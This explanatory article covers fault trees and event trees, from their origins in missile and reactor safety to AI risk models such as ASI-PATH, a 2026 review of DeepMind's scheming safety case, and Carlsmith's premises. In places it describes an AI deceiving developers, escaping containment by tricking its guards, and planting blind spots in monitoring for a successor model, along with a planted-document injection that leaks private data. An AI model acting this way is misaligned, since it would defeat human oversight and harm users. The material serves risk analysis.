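# Fault trees and event trees for AI harm

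## How fault trees and event trees work

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams that engineers use to study how accidents happen. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first mishap and works forward through whatever might stop it or make it worse. Both split a rare and complicated event with few or no records into parts that people can examine one at a time, and both let an analyst calculate the event's probability from the probabilities of its parts. Researchers now draw the same diagrams for harm from AI systems, such as a cyberattack that a criminal prepares with a language model.

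The fault tree came first. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived it in 1962, and it was first used successfully on the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, according to *Fault Tree for Safety*, Boeing's guide for its aircraft designers. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) reports that the missile's analysts needed only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of a motor and one for a faulty launch. Nuclear engineers took up the method later in the 1960s. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Commission's Saul Levine. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's document number, describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both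 how probable an accident is and what it would do. The study's team combined fault trees with event trees, which they adapted from the decision trees of business analysts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version in October 1975. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), critics attacked it so fiercely that the NRC disavowed the executive summary, and only the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island kept the study from becoming irrelevant.

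### Hazard, harm, scenario and risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as a source of possible harm, and harm as the damage that people actually suffer. A scenario is an ordered chain of events that leads from one hazard to one concrete harm. The paper follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, in defining risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick put the same idea as three questions in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

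The distinction between hazard and risk matters for AI. A model's ability to write a convincing fraudulent email is a hazard. The harm is the money that victims lose, which happens only if a criminal wants to use the model, safeguards fail to stop him, and a victim believes the email. Touzet and colleagues object that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what models are capable of. Such a measurement is an input to a risk model, but it doesn't include the probability that anyone gets hurt or the number of victims.

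### The fault tree

An analyst begins a fault tree by writing one unwanted outcome, the top event, at the top of the page. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. Their examples range from an airliner crash that kills several hundred people to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key. The analyst then asks what could cause the top event, writes the answers one level down, and asks the same of each answer. The analyst stops at basic events, which are the causes they choose not to break down further. If the aim is to calculate a probability, it is sensible to stop at the level where failure data exist.

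Between each event and the events beneath it stands a gate, a logical rule that says how the lower events combine. Nearly everything rests on two gates:

- An OR gate passes the fault upward if at least one of the lower events occurs.
- An AND gate passes it upward only if all of them occur.

Other gates exist, including one for events that must occur in a certain order, but Vesely and colleagues treat them all as special cases of the AND and OR gates. Boeing told its engineers to use an OR gate if an event would by itself cause the next higher event. Otherwise, they were to work out what was necessary and sufficient to cause it and use an AND gate.

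The handbook illustrates an OR gate with a valve that may be closed when it should be open because its hardware failed, somebody made a mistake, or a test is in progress. It illustrates an AND gate with a plant that loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. The three power supply failures jointly cause the blackout, whereas "closed through human error" is just a more specific description of "closed". Vesely and colleagues use this difference to check an analyst's work, because an AND gate is probably missing wherever the analyst finds one thing causing another across an OR gate.

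Under the No Miracles Rule, an analyst may not assume that a lucky malfunction will interrupt the accident. If a component would pass the fault along when working normally, the analyst assumes that it works normally. If it would stop the fault when working normally, it must fail for the accident to continue, and the analyst adds that failure under an AND gate. Safeguards enter the tree this way, so an output filter on an AI model appears as the event "the filter misses".

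Every event in the tree is binary, so a safeguard either works or fails. The tree includes only faults that could lead to its top event and that the analyst thought credible. This restriction may be a bigger problem for AI than for a reactor. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. They think language models fit this assumption poorly because they work in open-ended settings and nobody can readily inspect how they reach a decision.

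A fault tree is useful even without numbers, because an analyst can use its logic alone to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event. The logic also makes the tree convenient to quantify.

### Probabilities at the gates

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. For independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the probability that all of them occur is their product:

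**P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

The rule for an OR gate takes one more step. The output of an OR gate stays away only if every input stays away. The first input stays away with probability 1 − p₁, the second with probability 1 − p₂, and so on, and since the events are independent the analyst may multiply these figures. Subtracting the product from 1 leaves the probability that at least one input occurs:

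**P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Two faults with a probability of 0.1 each therefore give 0.01 under an AND gate and 0.19 under an OR gate. Adding the probabilities would give 0.20 for the OR gate, because it counts the case in which both faults occur twice. When the probabilities are small, the difference hardly matters, and analysts often just add. According to Vesely and colleagues, the result is accurate to within about ten percent when each probability is below 0.1. The error is on the safe side, because it makes the accident look slightly more probable than it is.

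Independence is a strong condition. The handbook mentions a resistor that overheats and so changes the chance that a transistor next to it fails. For such cases the AND rule takes a more general form, in which each probability is conditional on what has already happened:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)**

This form is always correct. The plain product is what remains of it when the conditions make no difference.

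### The event tree

An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event such as a burst pipe. The analyst lists the safeguards that should respond, in rough chronological order. At each safeguard, the path splits into one branch for success and another for failure. Each complete path through the tree is one possible course of the accident, with its own outcome.

NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the Reactor Safety Study, works through the example of a break in a reactor's cooling pipes. After the break, the reactor must shut down, emergency water must cool the core, other systems must remove radioactivity from the air in the containment building and carry off the heat, and the building must stay intact. Each of these five functions can succeed or fail, so there are 2⁵, or 32, different sequences.

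Many of the 32 sequences make no physical sense, so the study's team removed them. For example, if the first injection of emergency water fails, the core melts whether or not the pumps that should recirculate water later would have worked. The team left out reactor shutdown to keep the illustration simple and split emergency cooling into an early and a late phase, which again gave 32 sequences. Removing the meaningless ones left 12. The team then added a thirteenth for loss of electric power, because most of the emergency systems depend on it. This pruning is easier when the analyst puts the failures that affect others early in the tree.

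The probability of a sequence is the probability of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of the branch taken at each branch point. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) points out that the sequence is logically an AND gate drawn sideways. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the sequence, so an event tree can handle failures that depend on one another if the analyst enters the conditional probabilities. Analysts can easily forget to do this because the tree looks the same either way.

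### The hosted-model example

A small invented case shows both diagrams at work. A company runs a language model on its own servers, and customers reach it over the internet. Some people try to misuse it. Three safeguards stand in their way:

- The company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- An output filter, which is a separate program, checks each answer and blocks harmful ones.
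- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in what a customer asks over time, so that staff can close the account.

An attacker can also bypass all three if he has a copy of the model without safeguards, perhaps because somebody stole the model's files. The company and the probabilities are made up, and the probabilities are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

As a fault tree, the case has one top event, two gates and four basic events:

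```
Misuse attempt succeeds (top event)                  0.002998
└── OR
    ├── Attack through the hosted model succeeds     0.002
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── R: model fails to refuse             0.1
    │       ├── F: output filter misses              0.1
    │       └── M: account monitoring acts too late  0.2
    └── W: attacker holds a copy without safeguards  0.001
```

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. The AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 for the route through the hosted model. The OR gate combines this with the 0.001 for the unprotected copy to give 1 − (0.998 × 0.999) = 0.002998. If the company faces 1,000 attempts a year, it should therefore expect about 3 to succeed. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.003, which is 0.000002 too high because it double-counts the chance that both routes are open in the same attempt.

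The event tree for the same case begins with the attempt. The unprotected copy comes first, because an attacker who has one never meets the other safeguards:

```
Misuse attempt (initiating event)
├── W: attacker holds a copy (0.001) ............ SUCCEEDS  0.001
└── attacker holds no copy (0.999)
    ├── model refuses (0.9) ..................... stopped   0.8991
    └── R: model fails to refuse (0.1)
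        ├── filter blocks the answer (0.9) ...... stopped   0.08991
        └── F: filter misses (0.1)
            ├── monitoring acts in time (0.8) ... stopped   0.007992
            └── M: acts too late (0.2) .......... SUCCEEDS  0.001998
```

Four branch points could make 16 sequences, but only 5 need drawing, since nothing after a refusal or a block changes the ending. The probabilities of the two sequences that end in success add up to 0.001 + 0.001998 = 0.002998, the same answer as before. The event tree also shows where the other attempts fail. Of 1,000 attempts, refusal stops about 899, the filter about 90 and monitoring about 8. Of the 3 that remain, one uses the unprotected copy, which none of the three safeguards can affect.

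Both calculations assume that the four basic events are independent, and nothing in the story justifies that. The assumption means, for example, that a request that gets past the model's refusal training is no more likely than any other to produce an answer that gets past the filter. But an attacker who disguises a request so well that the model does not recognise it may receive an answer in the same disguise. The filter would then miss more than one in ten of the answers that reach it, and the figure of 0.002 for the hosted route would be too low. Safety engineers call it common-cause failure when two or more components fail for the same reason.

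Using the OR formula to find the chance of at least one success in a year requires a further assumption, that the 1,000 attempts are independent. The formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0.002998)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 95 percent. But one person with a stolen copy may use it a hundred times, so that successes come in clusters. The expected number would still be about 3 a year, with more years that have no successes and some that have many.

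### Joining the two trees

An event tree needs a probability for the failure at each branch point, but often no direct record of that failure exists. The Reactor Safety Study's team lacked such records for emergency cooling and the other safety functions, so they mainly used fault trees. They made the failure at a branch point the top event of a separate fault tree, broke it down to components whose failure rates they could estimate, and used the result as the probability at that branch. This practice became standard. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a full assessment of something as complex as the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and use hundreds of fault trees.

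In the hosted-model example, suppose the company doesn't know how often its filter misses, but knows two ways this can happen. The filter may be offline, with a probability of 0.04, or its classifier, which sorts answers into harmful and harmless, would pass the answer in question, with a probability of 0.0625. Either is enough for a miss, so an OR gate joins them, and the probability of a miss is 1 − (0.96 × 0.9375) = 0.1, the figure at the filter's branch point. The fault tree also makes this figure easier to argue about, since an engineer can check how often the filter goes offline without knowing anything about attackers.

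A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a critical event in the middle. The fault tree, on the left, shows the event's causes and the barriers that could prevent it. The event tree, on the right, shows the consequences and the barriers that could limit the damage. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. The causes on the left include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The preventive barriers include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and limits on computing power. On the right, the AI system gains resources and pursues its own goals, and the barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown and a response plan prepared in advance.

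For the hosted model, the knot would be the successful misuse attempt, and the fault tree above supplies the left side. The right side would be a new event tree, with branches for whether the attacker manages to use the help he got, whether somebody notices and stops him, and how many people he hurts. The estimate of 3 successes a year needs those branches to become an estimate of risk, because it covers only how often misuse succeeds and not how severe the harm is.

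## Fault trees of AI catastrophe

The top event of the hosted-model example was easy to define, because a misuse attempt either succeeds or fails. An AI catastrophe is harder to define, because nobody has observed one and authors disagree about what would count. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree, called ASI-PATH, for one kind of AI catastrophe. It covers catastrophes caused by artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Every step in building such a tree was open to dispute, including defining the top event, choosing the gates and deciding where to stop.

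### Choosing the top event

ASI-PATH's top event is a major global catastrophe that a superintelligence causes after gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological or other advantages that would let an AI dominate the world completely. Barrett and Baum deliberately do not specify how bad a major global catastrophe must be. Their only assumption about this is that losing control of the world to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe. They call this assumption contestable and do not endorse it, but they consider it a reasonable starting point because much of the literature makes it.

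This assumption makes loss of control an intermediate event, so the AI must first gain control and then use it to do harm. An analyst who thinks that loss of control is already the catastrophe would delete the second half of the tree. ASI-PATH has six conditions, three in each half. If each had an independent probability of 0.5, all six would hold with probability 0.016, but the three for loss of control would hold with probability 0.125, which is eight times as high.

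*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) uses a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough for an AI to threaten a catastrophe but not necessarily to rule the world. Sotala's example is an AI that acts too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. A tree that requires world domination under an AND gate leaves out this outcome.

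Control may also pass to AI systems slowly. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala lists four routes to a decisive advantage, including one in which people gradually hand over control as AI systems take up more of the economy. The literature survey in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a similar division of existential risk into "decisive" and "accumulative" types. A slow handover fits badly into a fault tree because each event in the tree either happens or doesn't.

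Authors who write about today's systems often define catastrophe by counting losses. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a definition by Clymer and colleagues that requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Google DeepMind has defined severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not review a safety claim without a threshold, so they set their own: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. (This is a different Barrett from the one who built ASI-PATH.)

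An ordinary software failure can cause more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. A fault tree whose top event is $1 billion in damage therefore needs branches for ordinary mistakes that involve neither superintelligence nor bad intent. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal, a recognised hazard, becomes a hazardous event only at $1 billion in damage, when somebody could reasonably foresee deaths, or only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who should decide.

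### The six conditions

With the top event fixed, the top of ASI-PATH looks like this:

```
Superintelligence causes a major global catastrophe
└── AND
    ├── It gains a decisive strategic advantage
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── 1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible
    │       ├── 2. Humans create a seed AI
    │       └── 3. Containment fails
    └── Its actions are unsafe
        └── AND
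            ├── 4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
            ├── 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe
            └── 6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

A seed AI is an AI that can improve its own software or hardware, so that each version builds a more intelligent successor. Barrett and Baum call this process a takeoff. Containment covers anything that stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, whether by limiting the takeoff or restraining the resulting superintelligence.

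The catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold, but some may hold almost automatically. Bostrom argues, for example, that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage, which would make condition 6 close to certain. Condition 5 is more disputed. Some authors expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative. Others, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argue that almost any simple goal is dangerous in a powerful system. An AI whose only goal was to play better chess might take the world's resources to do it.

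The six conditions are necessary only for the scenario that Barrett and Baum chose, which leaves out catastrophes that do not involve self-improving AI. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management* (2017), a book chapter by the same two authors, has a simpler tree in which people can also build a superintelligence directly, with an OR gate between the two routes. The probability at the top of ASI-PATH therefore covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, and an estimate for all kinds would need further branches under an OR gate. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this mixed form, in which a disaster happens if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds. The choice of form affects the estimate because the probability can only fall as conditions are added under an AND gate and can only rise as routes are added under an OR gate.

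### Routes to a seed AI, and the "other" nodes

Barrett and Baum break down conditions 2, 3 and 4 and leave the remaining three whole. For condition 2, they join three types of seed AI by OR logic:

- **AI of a new design.** This could be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about human level or above, possibly one that emerges from a network of AIs. It could also be a specialist that is below human level in most respects but good at AI research, or a "neuromorphic" system that copies part of the human brain.
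- **Whole brain emulation.** Engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model and run the simulation. All three steps are necessary, so they go under an AND gate.
- **Other seed AI.** This node covers any type that the authors did not think of.

Catch-all nodes like the last one appear throughout the model, including an "other" under AGI, another under new designs, and more among the ways to make goals safe and the ways to fail at it. They keep the logic complete, since leaving the catch-all out of an OR gate amounts to claiming that the list has no gaps. But nobody knows what is in a catch-all node, so there can be no evidence about it, and its probability has to be a guess about how complete the rest of the list is. That guess could matter a great deal if, as Jackson and colleagues argue, nobody can list most of the ways a language model might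 fail.

### Does containment need one success or two?

Containment in ASI-PATH has two layers. Takeoff limits stop the seed AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment restrains it if those limits fail. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either layer fails, which is an OR gate. In the next sentence, they restate this as the AI gaining its advantage if it takes off and nobody contains the result, which is an AND gate. If each layer fails independently with probability 0.5, containment fails with probability 0.75 under OR and 0.25 under AND.

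The AND gate fits the rest of the model. An OR gate would count an AI that takes off but stays contained as a containment failure, even though it has not gained a decisive advantage. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) supports this reading, stating that containment works either by limiting self-improvement or by preventing a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. If either is enough, both must fail for containment to fail.

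The choice of gate matters to a funder deciding what to pay for. Suppose better engineering cuts the failure probability of superintelligence containment from 0.5 to 0.1. With an AND gate, the probability that containment as a whole fails drops from 0.25 to 0.05, a cut of 80 percent. With an OR gate, it drops only from 0.75 to 0.55, because weak takeoff limits can still cause the failure on their own.

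The logic is clearer below these layers. Takeoff limits can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft takeoff, which is slow enough for them to do so. In either case the AI may get ahead through more hardware, faster hardware or smarter software. Superintelligence containment can fail because the developers never used any or because the AI escapes, perhaps by tricking the people who guard it.

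### Goal safety and the uncertain gates

Barrett and Baum had the most trouble with condition 4, the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. They offer two models of it and describe both as exploratory.

The first model sorts attempts to make the AI's goals safe into three categories. In the first, developers try to prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals are safe. In the second, they train the goals during the takeoff by reward and punishment. The third category covers every other approach. Each category contains the same block of five failures joined by an OR gate: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the implementation has errors, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes. Barrett and Baum treat the block as a reusable module, like a function in a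 computer program.

With this many OR branches, small probabilities combine into a much larger one. If each of the ten bottom nodes under one approach had an independent probability of 0.1, that approach would fail with probability 0.65.

The second model sorts attempts by what developers would have to build. Developers could build four measures into the seed AI before takeoff: goals that lead to a safe superintelligence, stability of those goals, openness to training during takeoff, and "other" measures. Another node covers measures people take during takeoff. Here Barrett and Baum did not know which gates to draw, so they labelled two of them "AND/OR?".

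The lower of these gates joins the failures of the four built-in measures. An AND gate would mean that any one measure is enough. For instance, an AI that stays open to training may not need safe goals at the start, because people can adjust them later. An OR gate would mean that all four are needed, since safe goals may be useless if they do not stay stable. The choice of gate is likely to matter more than any refinement of the four estimates. If each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.5, the AND gate gives a failure probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94.

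The upper gate joins the failure of the built-in measures to the failure of measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum suggest that a programmer could run every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each combination. If measures during takeoff also fail with probability 0.5, the results are:

| Lower gate (four built-in measures) | Upper gate (built-in and during takeoff) | Probability that goal safety fails |
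|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.03 |
| AND | OR | 0.53 |
| OR | AND | 0.47 |
| OR | OR | 0.97 |

With equal weights, the average is 0.5. But that number would mislead anyone who saw it without the table, because it combines a world in which goal safety almost always succeeds with one in which it almost never does.

The true logic might combine AND and OR. Together, Barrett and Baum's examples suggest that developers need either openness to training, or goals that are both safe and stable. Leaving the catch-all aside, the built-in measures would then fail if openness fails and at least one of the other two fails, which gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

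The effect of the catch-all measure also depends on the gate. Adding "other measures" to the first three raises the probability of failure from 0.875 to 0.94 under an OR gate, but lowers it from 0.125 to 0.06 under an AND gate. With an AND gate, an analyst could therefore make the AI look twice as safe by adding a measure that nobody has described.

### Interventions without probabilities

Barrett and Baum add five interventions to the tree as decision nodes, a device from influence diagrams, which show choices alongside chance events. Arrows run from each intervention to the events that it could make less likely:

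- Review boards could block risky projects and require containment.
- Funding and encouragement for safety research could affect all 30 ways of failing at goal safety.
- Enhanced human abilities could help people keep up with a soft takeoff.
- Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI system, could prevent escape.
- Enforcement by other AIs could do the same.

Each bottom node gets its own arrow because an intervention may work better on some nodes than on others. A review board might easily find a large neuromorphic project but miss an AI that emerges from existing networks. Barrett and Baum also warn that an intervention can backfire, for example if enhanced humans build an unsafe AI. But they draw no arrow from human enhancement to the creation of a seed AI, so an analyst who used the diagram unchanged would miss this side effect. They present their choice of arrows as illustrative.

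Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the tree because they considered the quantities too uncertain, and they left the research needed to estimate them for later. In their book chapter, they note that no empirical data exist for large parts of such a tree, so analysts would have to rely on expert judgment. They suggest asking superintelligence experts about the structure of the model and technology forecasters about the numbers, because expertise in one does not imply expertise in the other.

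Baum and colleagues then assigned illustrative probabilities to the six conditions and multiplied them, since every gate at the top is an AND gate. They gave conditions 1, 2 and 6 a probability of 1 and used the other three to represent a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom expects an AI to hide bad values until it is strong enough to act on them. Goertzel thinks an AI below human level would lie badly and people would catch it early, which would make containment (condition 3) more likely to succeed. The two also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values (condition 4) and whether an AI would develop them by itself (condition 5).

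This may be the best use of the tree, because it shows exactly where two people disagree. The multiplication is less reliable, because each probability must be conditional on the others, and the conditions affect one another. For instance, a hard takeoff makes containment harder and also leaves no time to train the AI's goals. The paper also makes a smaller error when it introduces the third number as the probability that the AI *is* contained. It should be the probability that containment fails, which is how the paper treats it later.

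### What has aged since 2017

Barrett and Baum cited the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as their example of recent progress, and several of their assumptions date from the same period.

ASI-PATH assumes that a project would build a seed AI, so people could tell whether and when it existed. According to Stephen Barrett and colleagues, Google's Gemini models already help write and review the code of the company that trains their successors, while people still direct the work. This self-improvement has no clear starting date. Containment in ASI-PATH often means separation, such as putting a metal box around the hardware or cutting the AI off from the world. The 2026 reviewers instead had to consider models that may have internet access, stored memory and permission to run code.

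Safety methods have also changed. Feakins and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers, and note that it still leaves a risk of harmful output. This common method involves no mathematical proof and happens long before any takeoff, so it would arguably fall under "other" in ASI-PATH.

### The 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case

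A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Stephen Barrett and colleagues reviewed this argument with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months.

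DeepMind's argument depends on an AND gate. DeepMind claims that a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. The reviewers think one might suffice. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could receive the information it needs in its instructions, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. They therefore recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

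The reviewers also looked for harms that require neither ability. They cite CrowdStrike and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty code deployment sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. These cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. But they count fully against DeepMind's main claim, which covers any severe harm from the model, not only harm from scheming.

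The reviewers describe two classes of pathway in place of ASI-PATH's single chain of six conditions. In harm-materialisation pathways, a model causes severe harm directly. It may be misaligned and act on its own, or an employee may give it too much access by mistake. In precursor pathways, a current model weakens safeguards and a more capable successor exploits the gaps.

A misaligned model that helps maintain monitoring or testing software could deliberately create a precursor by introducing small blind spots, so that its successor faces weaker tests and monitoring. The reviewers rate the plausibility of such routes as low to moderate but rising, with months or years between the sabotage and the harm. A precursor can also arise without misalignment, when staff delegate more and more work to AI until they no longer understand their own systems. The reviewers call this "functional loss of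 control" and consider it highly plausible unless the company maintains strong oversight. They give no probabilities for either route.

ASI-PATH has no obvious place for a precursor. It includes adversaries that interfere with an AI's goals, which can be other AIs, but not a model that damages the safeguards around its successors. Sabotage hurts nobody by itself but changes the probabilities of other events, often several at once, so adding it as another input under an OR gate would be wrong.

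In the hosted-model example, suppose an earlier model helped write the output filter and the monitoring rules, and left gaps that double their failure probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of the route through the hosted model then rises from 0.002 to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. With the unprotected copy included, about 9 in 1,000 misuse attempts succeed instead of 3. If the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the earlier model left these gaps, the expected number is about 3.6 in 1,000 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9).

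## Event trees and chains of conditional steps

The sabotage routes in the DeepMind review can take months or years to cause harm, and nobody may notice when they begin. That makes them hard to draw as an event tree, which needs a definite starting event. Many AI scenarios omit the starting event and use a chain of conditions, each with a probability that depends on the conditions before it.

### The initiating event

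For an event tree's calculation to work, its initiating event must meet three conditions. It must happen at an identifiable time, so that the analyst knows which safeguards come after it. It must be countable, because the calculation starts from its frequency or probability. And the analyst must be able to describe it without assuming that a later safeguard has already failed. A burst pipe meets all three conditions. A misuse attempt in the hosted-model example roughly meets them too, although an attacker who rewords one request fifty times could count as one attempt or fifty.

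Candidates for AI are easy to find but often fail one of these tests. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a web page from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, suggests several, including further training that changes the model's behaviour, a mistake about important information, a sudden jump in capabilities, and a jailbreak followed by hostile use of the model. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The jailbreak isn't separable, since it already includes the failure of a safeguard.

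The release of a model has a date, but one release exposes the company to every later attempt, so the analyst still has to count the attempts. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, also has a date, though the company may not learn of it for months. A theft changes the branches for every later attacker. Suppose a thief publishes the hosted model's weights and a fifth of attackers then obtain a copy. The probability that an attempt succeeds becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.2016, so about 202 of 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 3. The company would need one tree for attempts before a theft and another for attempts after it.

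A capability gained in training is harder to date, because developers learn of it only when they test for it, and a gradual increase in reliance on AI has no date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six risks. This works well for biological weapons, where the event is the release of an agent. It works less well for gradual loss of control, where the event is "AI displaces human labour", which would take years. According to the paper, environmental damage from data centres has no single triggering event, and almost anything could trigger a war in a world destabilised by an AI race.

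An analyst can always pick some event to start the tree, but the choice may leave out most of the explanation. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the paper offers as a precedent for gradual loss of control, almost $1 trillion of US market value vanished and largely returned in less than half an hour. One very large sell order set it off, and high-frequency trading algorithms then sold in response. A tree that starts with the order has a date and a clear sequence, but it omits the years in which traders handed trading over to algorithms. Some hazards need no triggering failure, and the STPA method starts from those.

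### Starting from aspects of the system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) present a framework, PRA for AI, that starts from the AI system's properties. They call these source aspects and sort them into capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access. The chain ends with terminal aspects, the parts of society or the natural world that are harmed.

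To find hazards, an assessor supposes that one aspect reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor also asks what could go wrong because of the system's strengths, its weaknesses, or a combination of the two. For example, an AI might plan very well but fail to understand the side effects of its plans.

The assessor then traces a pathway with six elements. In one of the paper's examples, the source aspect is a system's ability to take in outside documents, and the hazard next to it is that an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. As an intermediate step, the system adds the document to its store. The propagation operator, the framework's term for whatever carries a risk onward, is the recall of that text during an ordinary query. The system then obeys the instructions and forwards private data to a stranger,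 which is the hazard next to the terminal aspect, a person's privacy.

Assessors can build such a pathway in either direction. Forward chaining, aided by event trees, starts from a source aspect. For example, advanced reasoning lets a system exploit a security flaw, which disrupts infrastructure, which harms people. Backward chaining, aided by fault trees, starts from a harm. For example, mass manipulation of a society would require advanced psychological modelling, which in turn would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Working backward also helps assessors check whether the forward analysis missed anything.

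Like Jackson and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that designers can list an AI system's failures in advance. They add that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. The framework therefore uses broad bands of likelihood, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

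This widens the search for hazards but only postpones the problem of the initiating event. A capability has no frequency, so to judge how likely a scenario is, an assessor still needs something in it that happens at some rate. Multiplying wide probability bands also increases the uncertainty. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of the whole chain lies anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand.

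### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) accepts the need for exact numbers but warns readers not to rely on them too heavily. He asks whether, by 2070, AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

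| By 2070 | Probability, given all the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage above about $1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.14 |
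| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The table is one path through an event tree that starts from a state of technology instead of an initiating event. Each number is hard to judge because it is conditional on everything above it having come true. For row 5, the reader has to imagine that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. Alarmed governments might then act, which is a reason for a lower number, but developers would also have failed to prevent the damage, which is a reason for a higher one.

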